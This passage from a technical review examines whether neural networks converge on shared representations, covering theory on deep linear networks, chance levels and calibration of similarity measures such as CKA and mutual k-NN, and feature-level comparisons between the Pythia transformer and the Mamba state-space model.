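$Z(X)$ records which attributes the input has and is the same for every model. $M$ sets the strength of each attribute, $A$ gives each one a direction, and $\eta$ is error. All three depend on the network's design and training. Subtracting each model's average representation and normalising the result consistently made models' representations more similar, so part of the difference between them was easy to remove. Models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as expected if scarce data caused some of the error. But Bangachev and colleagues treat architecture and training together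 as sources of bias, so attention's share of that bias is unknown.

Training may also stop short of the optimum, and even a small shortfall can matter. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies a class of models that includes classifiers and GPT-style language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map connects their representations, though the map can still stretch the space and change which inputs are neighbours. Nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee that such a map exists.

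Two image classifiers can give almost identical answers while representing images differently. If both assign nearly all probability to one label for every picture, one can place its cats next to its dogs and the other can place them next to its trucks, as long as each cluster points clearly towards its own label. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the difference between two models' answers can shrink towards zero without their representations becoming more similar, and they found trained classifiers with similar performance and quite dissimilar representations. In their synthetic tests, wider networks had more similar representations, which fits the PRH. Still, a low loss doesn't determine which representation a model learns, so convergence also depends on which solution training tends to reach.

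### Perfect alignment in deep linear networks

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, proved that training can lead very different networks to the same representation, and Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain the proof in detail. Their model is the embedded deep linear network,

$$f(x)=M^O\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M^I x.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ to $W_D$. The matrices $M^I$ and $M^O$ stay fixed and stand for the rest of a larger network. The model has no attention or nonlinearity.

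Two of these networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. Each receives its own view of the data, $Z_Ax$ or $Z_Bx$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are invertible matrices that stand in for different modalities. Both learn to predict the same noisy labels, $y=V^{*}x+\epsilon$. According to the theorem, after training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of examples, every hidden layer of one network has the same kernel as every hidden layer of the other, up to a scaling factor.

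Fitting the data would not be enough to produce convergence. A hidden layer might place three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the second input is the nearest neighbour of the first. If the layer's first coordinate is multiplied by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10, the output is unchanged, but the second input moves to (10, 0) and the third becomes the nearest neighbour of the first. Almost all of the best-fitting solutions are misaligned in this way.

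SGD distinguishes between them because it moves in steps of finite size and reacts to random examples. With learning rate $\eta$, it behaves approximately as if it were minimising

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2,$$

the average loss plus a small penalty on the squared gradients of single examples. The labels are noisy, so single examples keep pulling on the weights even when the fit is as good as it can be. Among equally good fits, SGD drifts to the one where these pulls are weakest. Ziyin and Chuang call this an entropic force, after forces in physics that the energy alone does not explain.

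Stretching a hidden direction by a factor $s$ divides the squared gradient of the weights before it by $s^2$ and multiplies that of the weights after it by $s^2$. If the two start at 16 and 1, the total is $16/s^2+s^2$. This falls from 17 to its minimum of 8 at $s=2$, where both terms are 4. So the layer is no longer free to stretch as it likes. The same balancing in every direction fixes the hidden representation as

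$$h(x)=c\,R\,\sqrt{S}\,E_r\,\Sigma_x^{-1/2}x.$$

$\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the original data, and $S$ and $E_r$ come from the singular value decomposition of $\sqrt{\Sigma_\epsilon}\,V^{*}\sqrt{\Sigma_x}$, where $\Sigma_\epsilon$ is the covariance of the label noise. The fixed matrices, the network's own view of the data and the position of the layer no longer appear in the expression. Two networks can differ only in the scale $c$ and the rotation $R$, and neither affects their similarity.

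Ziyin and colleagues confirmed the prediction in six-layer networks trained on randomly transformed images of handwritten digits. All pairs of layers aligned, in both linear networks and networks with a mild nonlinearity (tanh).

Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break the result, some of them common in practice. One is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. It balances the sizes of the weights instead of their gradients, so the hidden layers keep traces of each network's own view of the data. Huh and colleagues name weight decay as a possible source of the simplicity bias that drives convergence, but in this model it works against convergence.

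Transforming the labels also breaks the alignment, although transforming the inputs does not. Two networks that predict different things therefore may not align, which is a problem for a hypothesis about models with different objectives. Ziyin and Chuang say that experiments have not yet confirmed this prediction. Alignment also fails if each network's data has relevant features that the other's lacks.

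The remaining three concern the course of training. If the steps are infinitely small, the entropic force vanishes and the network retains traces of its initial weights. Training may stall at a saddle point, where the fit is worse than it could be. Or the aligned solution may lie where the loss is too sharply curved for training to settle with steps of normal size.

It is unclear how far the theorem applies to nonlinear networks. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis et al., 2026) studied two-layer nonlinear networks that learn a linear function. With four or more hidden neurons, infinitely many arrangements of the neurons fit the function perfectly, but from very small initial weights, SGD turned every neuron towards one of two opposite directions. Each neuron's contribution depends on its initial weights, but neurons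 that point the same way respond in proportion to each other, so the kernel should be nearly the same however the contributions are divided among them.

Spare neurons can undo this kind of agreement. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that one can add hidden features that the output ignores and amplify them until they dominate the network's kernel, without changing what the network computes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) accordingly derives strong alignment for minimal solutions to hard tasks, and extends the analysis to transformers.

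The entropic force also acts on attention layers. Ziyin and Chuang note that the same balance holds between a layer's query and key matrices, because the loss depends only on their product. But the rest of the proof requires a linear network, so it doesn't show that two transformers will align perfectly.

### Circles from word counts

Word embeddings provide a test on real text. An embedding model such as word2vec has no attention. It learns from which words occur near each other and gives each word a single vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. In many language models, the representations of the twelve months form a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) shows that this circle already exists in word embeddings and derives it from the statistics of text.

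They counted co-occurrences in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and computed a score for every pair of words,

$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

This score is close to the PMI for words that appear together about as often as chance predicts, but it never exceeds 2. ("Ski" and "snow" in the example above would score 1.8 instead of 3.0.) They then found vectors whose inner products reproduce the scores as well as possible. These vectors closely approximate the ones word2vec learns.

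The scores for months depend almost entirely on how far apart the months are, so January relates to March much as June relates to August. An example with four seasons shows why this symmetry produces a circle. Suppose each season scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite one. The inner products match these scores if every season has a first coordinate of 0.71 and the other two coordinates are (0.71, 0) for winter, (0, 0.71) for spring, (−0.71, 0) for summer and (0, −0.71) for autumn. These points lie on a circle in seasonal order. Any other exact solution is a rotation or reflection of this one.

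The vectors for the twelve months also contain faster waves, but the strongest wave is the slowest, which completes one cycle a year. Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so their vectors form an open curve. US states co-occur less the farther apart they are on a map, and the main directions of their vectors vary slowly across the country. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes inside the transformer Gemma 2 2B.

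The months still formed a circle after all direct co-occurrences between them were removed. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which goes with December, and "beach", which goes with August, and these links are enough to put the months in order. Ten seasonal words were enough, but number words did not work. This may help explain why models trained on different texts agree, since they don't need to have seen the same pairs of words together.

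Gemma's representations also contain patterns that have nothing to do with the world. Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, and it represents years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, as similar. For US states, its strongest direction separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left that direction out of their comparison. Two language models that split text in the same way could share such patterns, and CKA would weight such a strong direction heavily.

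Attention is therefore not necessary for these shapes, or for alignment in deep linear networks. These results don't measure how much attention adds in a large model, but the word "May" suggests what it could add. A word embedding has only one vector for both the month and the verb, which pulls "May" off the circle. When Gemma processes "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer. This improvement depends on the other words in the sentence, and Gemma uses attention to bring in information from them.

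## How much measured similarity comes from chance or from untrained architecture?

Two networks can get a high similarity score without having learned anything. Wide representations score well on CKA by chance when there are few inputs, and two untrained networks of the same design may process the same inputs in similar ways. Neither kind of similarity is evidence that models converge on reality, though attention could cause the similarity between untrained networks.

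### Why wide models look alike

Suppose the representations of two models are pure noise, with $p$ independent random numbers for each of $n$ inputs and no connection between the models. One might expect a CKA near zero. But the numerator of CKA adds up the squares of the $p^2$ entries of $Y^{\top}X$. Each entry is a sum of $n$ random products, and its square is about $n$ on average, so the total is about $p^2n$. In $X^{\top}X$, the $p$ diagonal entries are each about $n$, and the squares of the other entries, roughly $p^2$ of them, are again about $n$. The denominator is therefore about $pn^2+p^2n$, and

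$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{p^2n}{pn^2+p^2n}=\frac{p}{p+n}.$$

With 800 inputs, two unrelated models score about 0.79 if they have 3,000 features and 0.11 if they have 100. Gröger and colleagues call this effect the width confounder. In the PRH's caption test, the models' ratio of features to inputs ranges from 0.19 to 8, and the formula gives chance levels from 0.16 to 0.89 for noise with those ratios.

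Width can inflate CKA even when two models share a real signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the signal would give a CKA of, say, 0.25 with unlimited inputs, the measured score still approaches 1 as the models get wider and the number of inputs stays the same.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt, however, that intuitions from random matrices apply to real representations, which are highly structured. They propose that wider models may really be more alike. More dimensions leave room to give each attribute a direction nearly at right angles to the others, so the attributes interfere less. In 30 models, they found that the directions of attributes came closer to right angles as width increased.

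The chance level of CKA for real features depends on how many directions they actually use. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances of a representation along its principal components, its effective dimension is

$$D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Three equal variances give an effective dimension of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give only 1.5. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that randomly pairing the inputs of models A and B gives an expected CKA of exactly $\sqrt{D_AD_B}/(n-1)$, where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the models' effective dimensions and $n$ is the number of inputs. For noise with 3,000 features and 800 inputs, $D$ is about 632, which again gives 0.79. If both models have 3,000 features but an effective dimension of 20, the expected CKA drops to 0.025.

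So a model's width alone doesn't determine the bias in CKA. If replacing attention changed how evenly a model's representations spread over their dimensions, its CKA with other models could change even if their real agreement did not. Mutual k-NN avoids this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on the features.

CKA also has a weakness unrelated to chance. *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* shows that one can greatly change a network's CKA without substantially changing what the network does.

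### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that the picture of a dog may now go with the caption of a bridge. Each model's own geometry stays intact, including its effective dimension, but any real correspondence is gone. They recompute the score for several hundred shuffles and set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

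$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and anything up to 0.5 becomes 0. A perfect score remains 1.

Scores also need a correction for depth, because the caption test keeps only the best match between layers, and two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs that could match well by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once, take the best match among the shuffled layers, and derive the threshold from those maxima. Correcting each pair of layers first and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because in their simulations with pure noise, scores corrected that way still rose with the number of layers.

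They then recalculated the caption test for 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one set of points can be rotated onto another, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual k-NN with $k=10$, it hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

After calibration, all 204 pairs still had a CKA significantly above chance, but most of the rise in global similarity with capability disappeared. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs showed no alignment, so the models matched on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the PRH with an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on shared local neighbourhoods.

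### A dispute over the best layer

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the global trend. The chance level of CKA varies across layers because effective dimension does. Calibrating the maximum CKA over layers therefore tends to produce a threshold determined by the layers with the highest chance level, even if the best match occurs in other layers.

Suppose a small language model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.40 and a large one's is 0.50. In the small model, no layer has a chance level above 0.10. In the large model, a layer other than the best-matching one has a chance level of 0.35. With thresholds at those levels, the calibrated score is 0.33 for the small model and 0.23 for the large one, so that layer's chance level reverses the order of the two models.

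Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and best-layer CKA, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the highest chance level. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed middle or final layers, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

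The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. One of Gröger and colleagues' results also fits the explanation poorly. Unbiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, so its trend should have survived calibration, but its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01. In Shi and colleagues' model families, calibration changed this score's trend by at most 0.06.

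Preprocessing can matter as much as calibration. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme feature values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in mutual k-NN from 0.84 to −0.92. Mutual k-NN resists the bias from width, but the few extreme values in transformers can still reverse its trend.

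### Neighbours or distances?

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that comparing CKA with mutual k-NN changes two things at once. Mutual k-NN is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and count the links that two models' trees share.

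After calibration, this tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. Across the 204 pairs of models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. Next, You and colleagues gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. Under a moderately strict version of this rule, only 5.8% of the neighbour score and 5.5% of the tree score remained, and the rise with model size flattened. In their view, models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between inputs.

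The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. Most of the tree score therefore measures nearest-neighbour agreement again. The remaining links overlapped more than chance predicts in nearly all pairs of models, but the researchers could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

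### How local is the agreement?

With 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%. They may not be very similar to the input, because the set may contain nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original queries and added more and more pictures and captions as possible neighbours. Neighbour overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose as the one in the query, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car.

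An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level, so the models share something even at this scale. But Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at any scale. When they set $k$ to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the agreement Gröger and colleagues call local is really agreement about broad categories.

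Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly built into the measure, since ten neighbours cover a smaller region as the collection grows. But how far overlap falls also depends on the models compared. As their test collection grew to 16,384 captioned photographs, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell much more slowly between vision models, and hardly at all between copies of the language model Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. Close agreement is therefore possible in a dense collection, though these vision and language models don't show it.

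Koepke and colleagues found a similar gap with ImageNet photographs and 500-word captions. They ranked all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. Measured by CKA, the figure was 83% to 92%, because CKA depends mostly on a few strong directions. The rankings correlated at 0.75 with only the three strongest directions of each representation and at 0.55 with all directions.

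DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA both use attention, as do pairs such as DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, or two sizes of OpenLLaMA, whose overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Sharing attention is therefore not enough to produce fine-grained agreement between an image model and a text model. It could still contribute to the coarse agreement, or to the similarity between models of the same kind of data.

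### Untrained transformers

Calibration removes similarity due to chance, but not similarity due to architecture. If two untrained transformers in effect counted shared words, their representations would be similar on the real inputs but not on shuffled ones, so they would pass the test. Measuring how much similarity training adds therefore requires comparing trained models with untrained ones.

Usama and Chang compared 14 language models from eight families before and after training. All were transformers with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each from benchmarks of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and recorded the representation of the last token of each prompt. The average CKA between models fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang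 conclude that training makes transformers' representations less similar.

The CKA figures are weak evidence for this. Usama and Chang used the uncorrected form of CKA, which would give noise a score of 0.79 with 3,000 features and 800 inputs. Models of this size commonly have around 3,000 features per token, and the paper reports no shuffled baseline. Usama and Chang acknowledge that the ratio of inputs to features affects CKA, but respond that they centred the features and checked the result with neighbour overlap. Centring does not lower the score for noise, because the 0.79 figure already assumes centred features.

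The chance level for the trained models cannot be 0.79, since they scored well below it. Their features must have a lower effective dimension than noise. If the untrained models' features are spread more evenly than the trained models', some of the gap between the untrained score of 0.864 and the trained score of 0.612 reflects different chance levels rather than different amounts of agreement.

Neighbour overlap is a better check. With five neighbours and 800 problems, the overlap expected by chance is 5/799, or about 0.006. If every neighbour came from the same benchmark as the problem but was otherwise random, the expected overlap would still be only 5/199, or 0.025. The untrained models shared about three of every five neighbours, an overlap of about 0.6. That is too high to be chance, and the models had no training to learn from, so they must preserve some structure of the text itself.

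Gröger and colleagues obtained a different result with unrelated random networks. When they gave two such networks the same random inputs, the calibrated CKA was zero. But random inputs with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so they have little structure for a network to pass on. Text has more structure, because sentences about the same subject share words and problems from the same benchmark share a format.

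It is uncertain whether training makes the models less alike, because the trained figure of 0.612 is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures for individual layers. The trained models have a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep layers, both higher than the untrained average, but 0.000 at the embedding layer, where the network looks up a vector for each token. The mean of these three values is 0.62, but Usama and Chang do not state which layers the 0.612 covers. If it includes the embedding layer and the untrained figure doesn't, trained models could be more similar than untrained ones through most of the network.

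### What the zero at the embedding layer suggests

Usama and Chang attribute the CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer to the models' different vocabularies, and infer that similarity emerges through learned transformations. That inference is hard to defend when untrained models are so similar. The value of 0.000 is also suspiciously low. Any representation that varies at all has an effective dimension of at least 1, so even unrelated models should have an average CKA of at least 1/799, or about 0.001.

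A likelier explanation is that the prompts all end with the same token, as prompts built from a template often do. The embedding layer would then give that position the same vector for every problem, and centring would reduce those vectors to zero, leaving nothing to compare.

If the last token is always the same, information about the rest of the problem can reach its position only through attention, because residual connections, layer normalisation and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Attention must then have carried all the information behind the similarity between untrained models. Usama and Chang attribute that similarity to the shared design of transformers, including residual connections and layer normalisation, so their experiment would reveal more about attention than they claim.

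This still would not show that attention is special, because an untrained network with another token mixer, such as plain averaging over all earlier tokens, might produce neighbours just as similar. Residual connections and normalisation could also affect how much of the mixed information survives from layer to layer. If the prompts end in different tokens after all, residual connections alone could account for part of the similarity.

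### Hard problems and diffuse attention

Usama and Chang propose a more specific role for attention, based on how similarity between the trained models varies with problem difficulty. Average CKA was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on easy problems, which at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. This is surprising because, if models converge because they represent reality correctly, we would expect them to agree more on the problems they solve.

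The two groups, with 201 hard and 224 easy problems, are too close in size for that difference to explain the gap. The pattern also appeared in two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and in four models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. For these four, CKA was 0.962 on the 173 problems that all of them failed and 0.827 on the 100 that all of them solved. Having fewer problems raises the chance level of CKA, so the difference in group size should have made CKA higher on the easy problems, not lower.

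But the pattern does not hold for every kind of problem. It was clear in science and in common misconceptions but almost absent in everyday situations, where the gap was 0.007. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They say they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

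Their proposed cause is diffuse attention. On hard problems, heads may spread their weights over many tokens and so come close to plain averaging. Usama and Chang measured the spread by entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i a_i\ln a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the weight on token $i$. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of about 0.83, and equal weights on three tokens have the maximum, 1.10. In six models, the correlation between entropy and difficulty was between −0.41 and −0.48.

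Usama and Chang define difficulty as the number of models that answered correctly, so a high value means an easy problem. The negative correlation therefore means that attention is more diffuse on harder problems, which is consistent with the proposal. A correlation of this size accounts for 17% to 23% of the variation in entropy.

Prompt length could produce the same correlation. The maximum entropy grows with the number of tokens, from 3.9 for equal weights on 50 tokens to 5.3 for 200. If hard problems tend to be longer, their entropy will be higher even if the heads are no less selective. Usama and Chang report no control for length. They also correlated entropy with difficulty rather than with similarity, so hard problems could have diffuse attention and similar representations for unrelated reasons. Harder mathematics problems had less similar representations, which suggests that the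 reasons are unrelated, unless attention behaves differently in mathematics.

Usama and Chang's only intervention on attention was to switch off single heads at three depths in six models. Removing the most influential head changed up to 63% of a model's answers to problems it had previously solved, so a single head can matter a great deal for performance. However, they did not measure whether removing heads made the models more or less similar.

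## Do language models without attention learn the same features?

To find out what a language model learns without attention, researchers need to train one built without it on the same text as a transformer. Switching off heads in a trained transformer can't show this, because the model has already learned with them. Researchers have mostly used Mamba, the state-space model whose tokens also cluster.

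### How a Mamba layer works

Mamba keeps its summary of the past in a state $h$ of fixed size. As Gu and Dao (2023) explain in *Mamba*, the layer updates this state once per token:

$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\,h_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input from token $t$ and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ determines how the new token is added to it, and $C_t$ determines what the layer reads out. Earlier SSMs used the same three settings for every token, so they could retrieve what came four steps ago but could not skip a filler word such as "um". Gu and Dao made the settings depend on the current token, which they call selection.

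In the simplest case, selection is a single gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1, computed from the token:

$$h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t\,x_t.$$

Suppose the state starts at zero and three tokens have gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. After the third token, the state is $0.405x_1+0.05x_2+0.5x_3$. The second token has a weight of only 0.05 because its gate was nearly closed.

Before this recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. Afterward, the layer multiplies the recurrence's output by another gate, computed from the token's own vector, and adds the product to the residual stream. Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers, and two of its layers have about as many parameters as one transformer layer.

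### A transformer to compare it with

Pythia is a family of open transformer language models from the research group EleutherAI. Gu and Dao trained Mamba with Pythia's tokenizer, on the same corpus (the Pile) and for the same 300 billion tokens. The smallest Mamba has 130 million parameters, and its Pythia counterpart has 160 million. Pythia has about 30 million of its parameters only because it stores separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. Both models represent each token with 768 numbers.

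However, they don't predict text equally well. On held-out text from the Pile, Gu and Dao report a perplexity of 10.56 for Mamba-130M and 29.64 for Pythia-160M. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. At 1.4 billion parameters the gap is much smaller, with 6.80 for Mamba and 7.51 for Pythia. If weak models align poorly, as the PRH claims, this difference in performance should make the small pair look less alike than the difference in architecture alone would.

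### Matching features across the two models

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared these two small models, Pythia and Mamba, feature by feature. They found almost no similarity between the models' individual neurons, but neurons are a poor unit for this comparison because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream after every layer. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

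$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The SAE is trained to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping the activations $f_i$ small, so that only a few features are active on any token. Ideally each feature then stands for one thing, such as an opening bracket or a website address. Each SAE had 24,576 features.

Wang and colleagues ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly every feature fired on every token. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose activations correlated with it most. They then repeated this for two easier comparisons, one between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and one between two sets of SAEs trained on a single Pythia model.

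| Comparison | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Two Pythias | SAE training, model seed | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | SAE training, model seed, architecture | 0.74 |

Two SAEs never learn quite the same features, even when trained on the same model, so the correlation between their features fell 0.19 short of perfect. Comparing two Pythia models trained from different seeds lowered the correlation by another 0.05, and comparing Pythia with Mamba lowered it by only 0.02 more. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and for more than 60%, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model.

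The matched features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers most often matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The correspondence was slightly uneven, since Mamba's first seven layers mostly matched Pythia's first three. Wang and colleagues got nearly the same results with RWKV, a recurrent language model of similar size, with slightly lower correlations.

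### How much to trust the 0.02

Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many SAEs. Each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidate matches in Mamba and 294,912 in the other Pythia. Having more candidates makes the best match closer, even by luck. Neighbouring layers also share many features, which each SAE learns slightly differently, so the additional SAEs give each Pythia feature more chances of a close match. The true effect of changing the architecture is therefore probably larger than 0.02, unless the difference in skill offsets this bias.

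Searching in the other direction, from Mamba's features to Pythia's, removes the advantage. The correlations in that direction were even higher, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which are easier to match. So the reverse search doesn't establish how large the bias is.

Simple features are a problem for the main result too. Wang and colleagues found that features with a correlation near 1 mostly fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. The two models split text into the same tokens, and residual connections carry each token's identity through the network. Two models could therefore share a feature for "(" even if neither moved information between tokens. Running the same test on untrained models would show how many matches arise this way, but Wang and colleagues did not do so.

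Features that depend on context are a better test of attention. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from 1, for a single token, to 5, for a theme such as "feelings of togetherness". More complex features had worse matches. Complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features below 0.2 had no clear meaning.

Complex features can be similar even when their correlation is low. If a feature in Pythia and one in Mamba fire on only the same two tokens of a long text, with strengths 5 and 1 in Pythia and 1 and 5 in Mamba, their correlation is about 10/26, or 0.38. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythias, so the decline isn't specific to Mamba. But the 0.02 is an average over all features, and many features that match easily could mask a larger loss among the complex ones. For 90% of the features, the correlation changed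 by between −0.22 and 0.14 when Mamba replaced the other Pythia, so some features matched much less well.

SAEs also capture only some of what a model represents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rare features the SAEs missed may differ more between architectures.

### Similar circuits from different parts

Two models could have the same features but compute them differently. Wang and colleagues checked this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. For example, if "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, a model should predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again.

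In transformers, two attention heads work together to complete repeated sequences. The first copies information about each token into the vector for the next token, so the vector for "Potter" records that "Harry" came before. When "Harry" appears again, the second, in a later layer, finds the token that followed "Harry" last time and raises the probability of "Potter".

Wang and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Mamba by replacing parts of its computation with values from a run on an altered text and measuring how far the score for the correct token fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, whether the two occurrences were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing the state in layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and replacing it in most other layers had almost none. Within layer 17, replacing the input to the state at "Potter" had no effect, but replacing the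 input one token later lowered the score by 9 to 17 points.

The information enters late because the short convolution first combines "Harry" and "Potter" at the position after "Potter". The pair enters the state only after that, and the model can then retrieve it at the second "Harry". Wang and colleagues call this delay "off-by-one" and don't know why Mamba learns it, since the model could store the pair without the delay. They saw it again in a task about which of two people receives an object. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) also reports that a convolution in layer 39 of a deeper Mamba shifts names forward by one position.

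Both models learn to store pairs and look them up, but not every SSM does. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) compared several designs on a task that requires recalling the value paired with a key. Transformers and one SSM, Based, solved it by induction. Most other SSMs computed the association only at the last position, in a single layer. Mamba also used induction, but through its short convolutions rather than its state. On a harder version of the task, Mamba without the convolutions could learn the kind of induction found in attention models.

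For retrieval in general, *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) finds the same two stages in transformers and SSMs. One part of the network summarises each segment of the text, such as an answer option, in a single token, and a later part retrieves the relevant summary. The patterns in SSMs are smoother and less distinct than those in transformers. This is reasonably good evidence that the task favours certain algorithms and that networks implement them with the components available to them.

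### A second comparison, with a weaker measure

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues report even stronger agreement in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026). They trained an SAE on the middle layer of Mamba-130M and compared it with an existing SAE for the middle layer of Pythia-70M, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored each pair of features by the Jaccard index, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. By their criterion, 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features aligned with a feature in Pythia.

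Their three exceptions concern formatting and document structure. One Mamba feature responds to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another to the slashes in web addresses. The third responds to a mix of slashes, hyphens, capital letters and times in tables, whereas its closest match in Pythia responds to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state explains these differences. Without attention, Mamba may need cues for when to reset its state, and it may save space by using one feature for several unrelated kinds of formatting.

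The 99.98% figure deserves little weight. Nagaraj and colleagues counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, and they chose that threshold after seeing the scores, which all lay between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features each fire on 100 tokens, a score of 0.35 means they fire together on only about 52.

No pair scored higher, which is also strange because Wang and colleagues found many nearly perfect matches. Perhaps the features were not sparse. Nagaraj and colleagues treated a feature as active whenever its value exceeded zero. If a Mamba feature is active on 40% of tokens and some Pythia feature is active on all of them, their score is 0.40 even if they are unrelated. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often features are active or what scores would be expected by chance.

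The explanation for the exceptions is also uncertain. The Pythia SAE had 32,768 features, and a smaller dictionary can itself force unrelated things into one feature. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this and present the idea about Mamba's state as a hypothesis.

### The same features can give different neighbours

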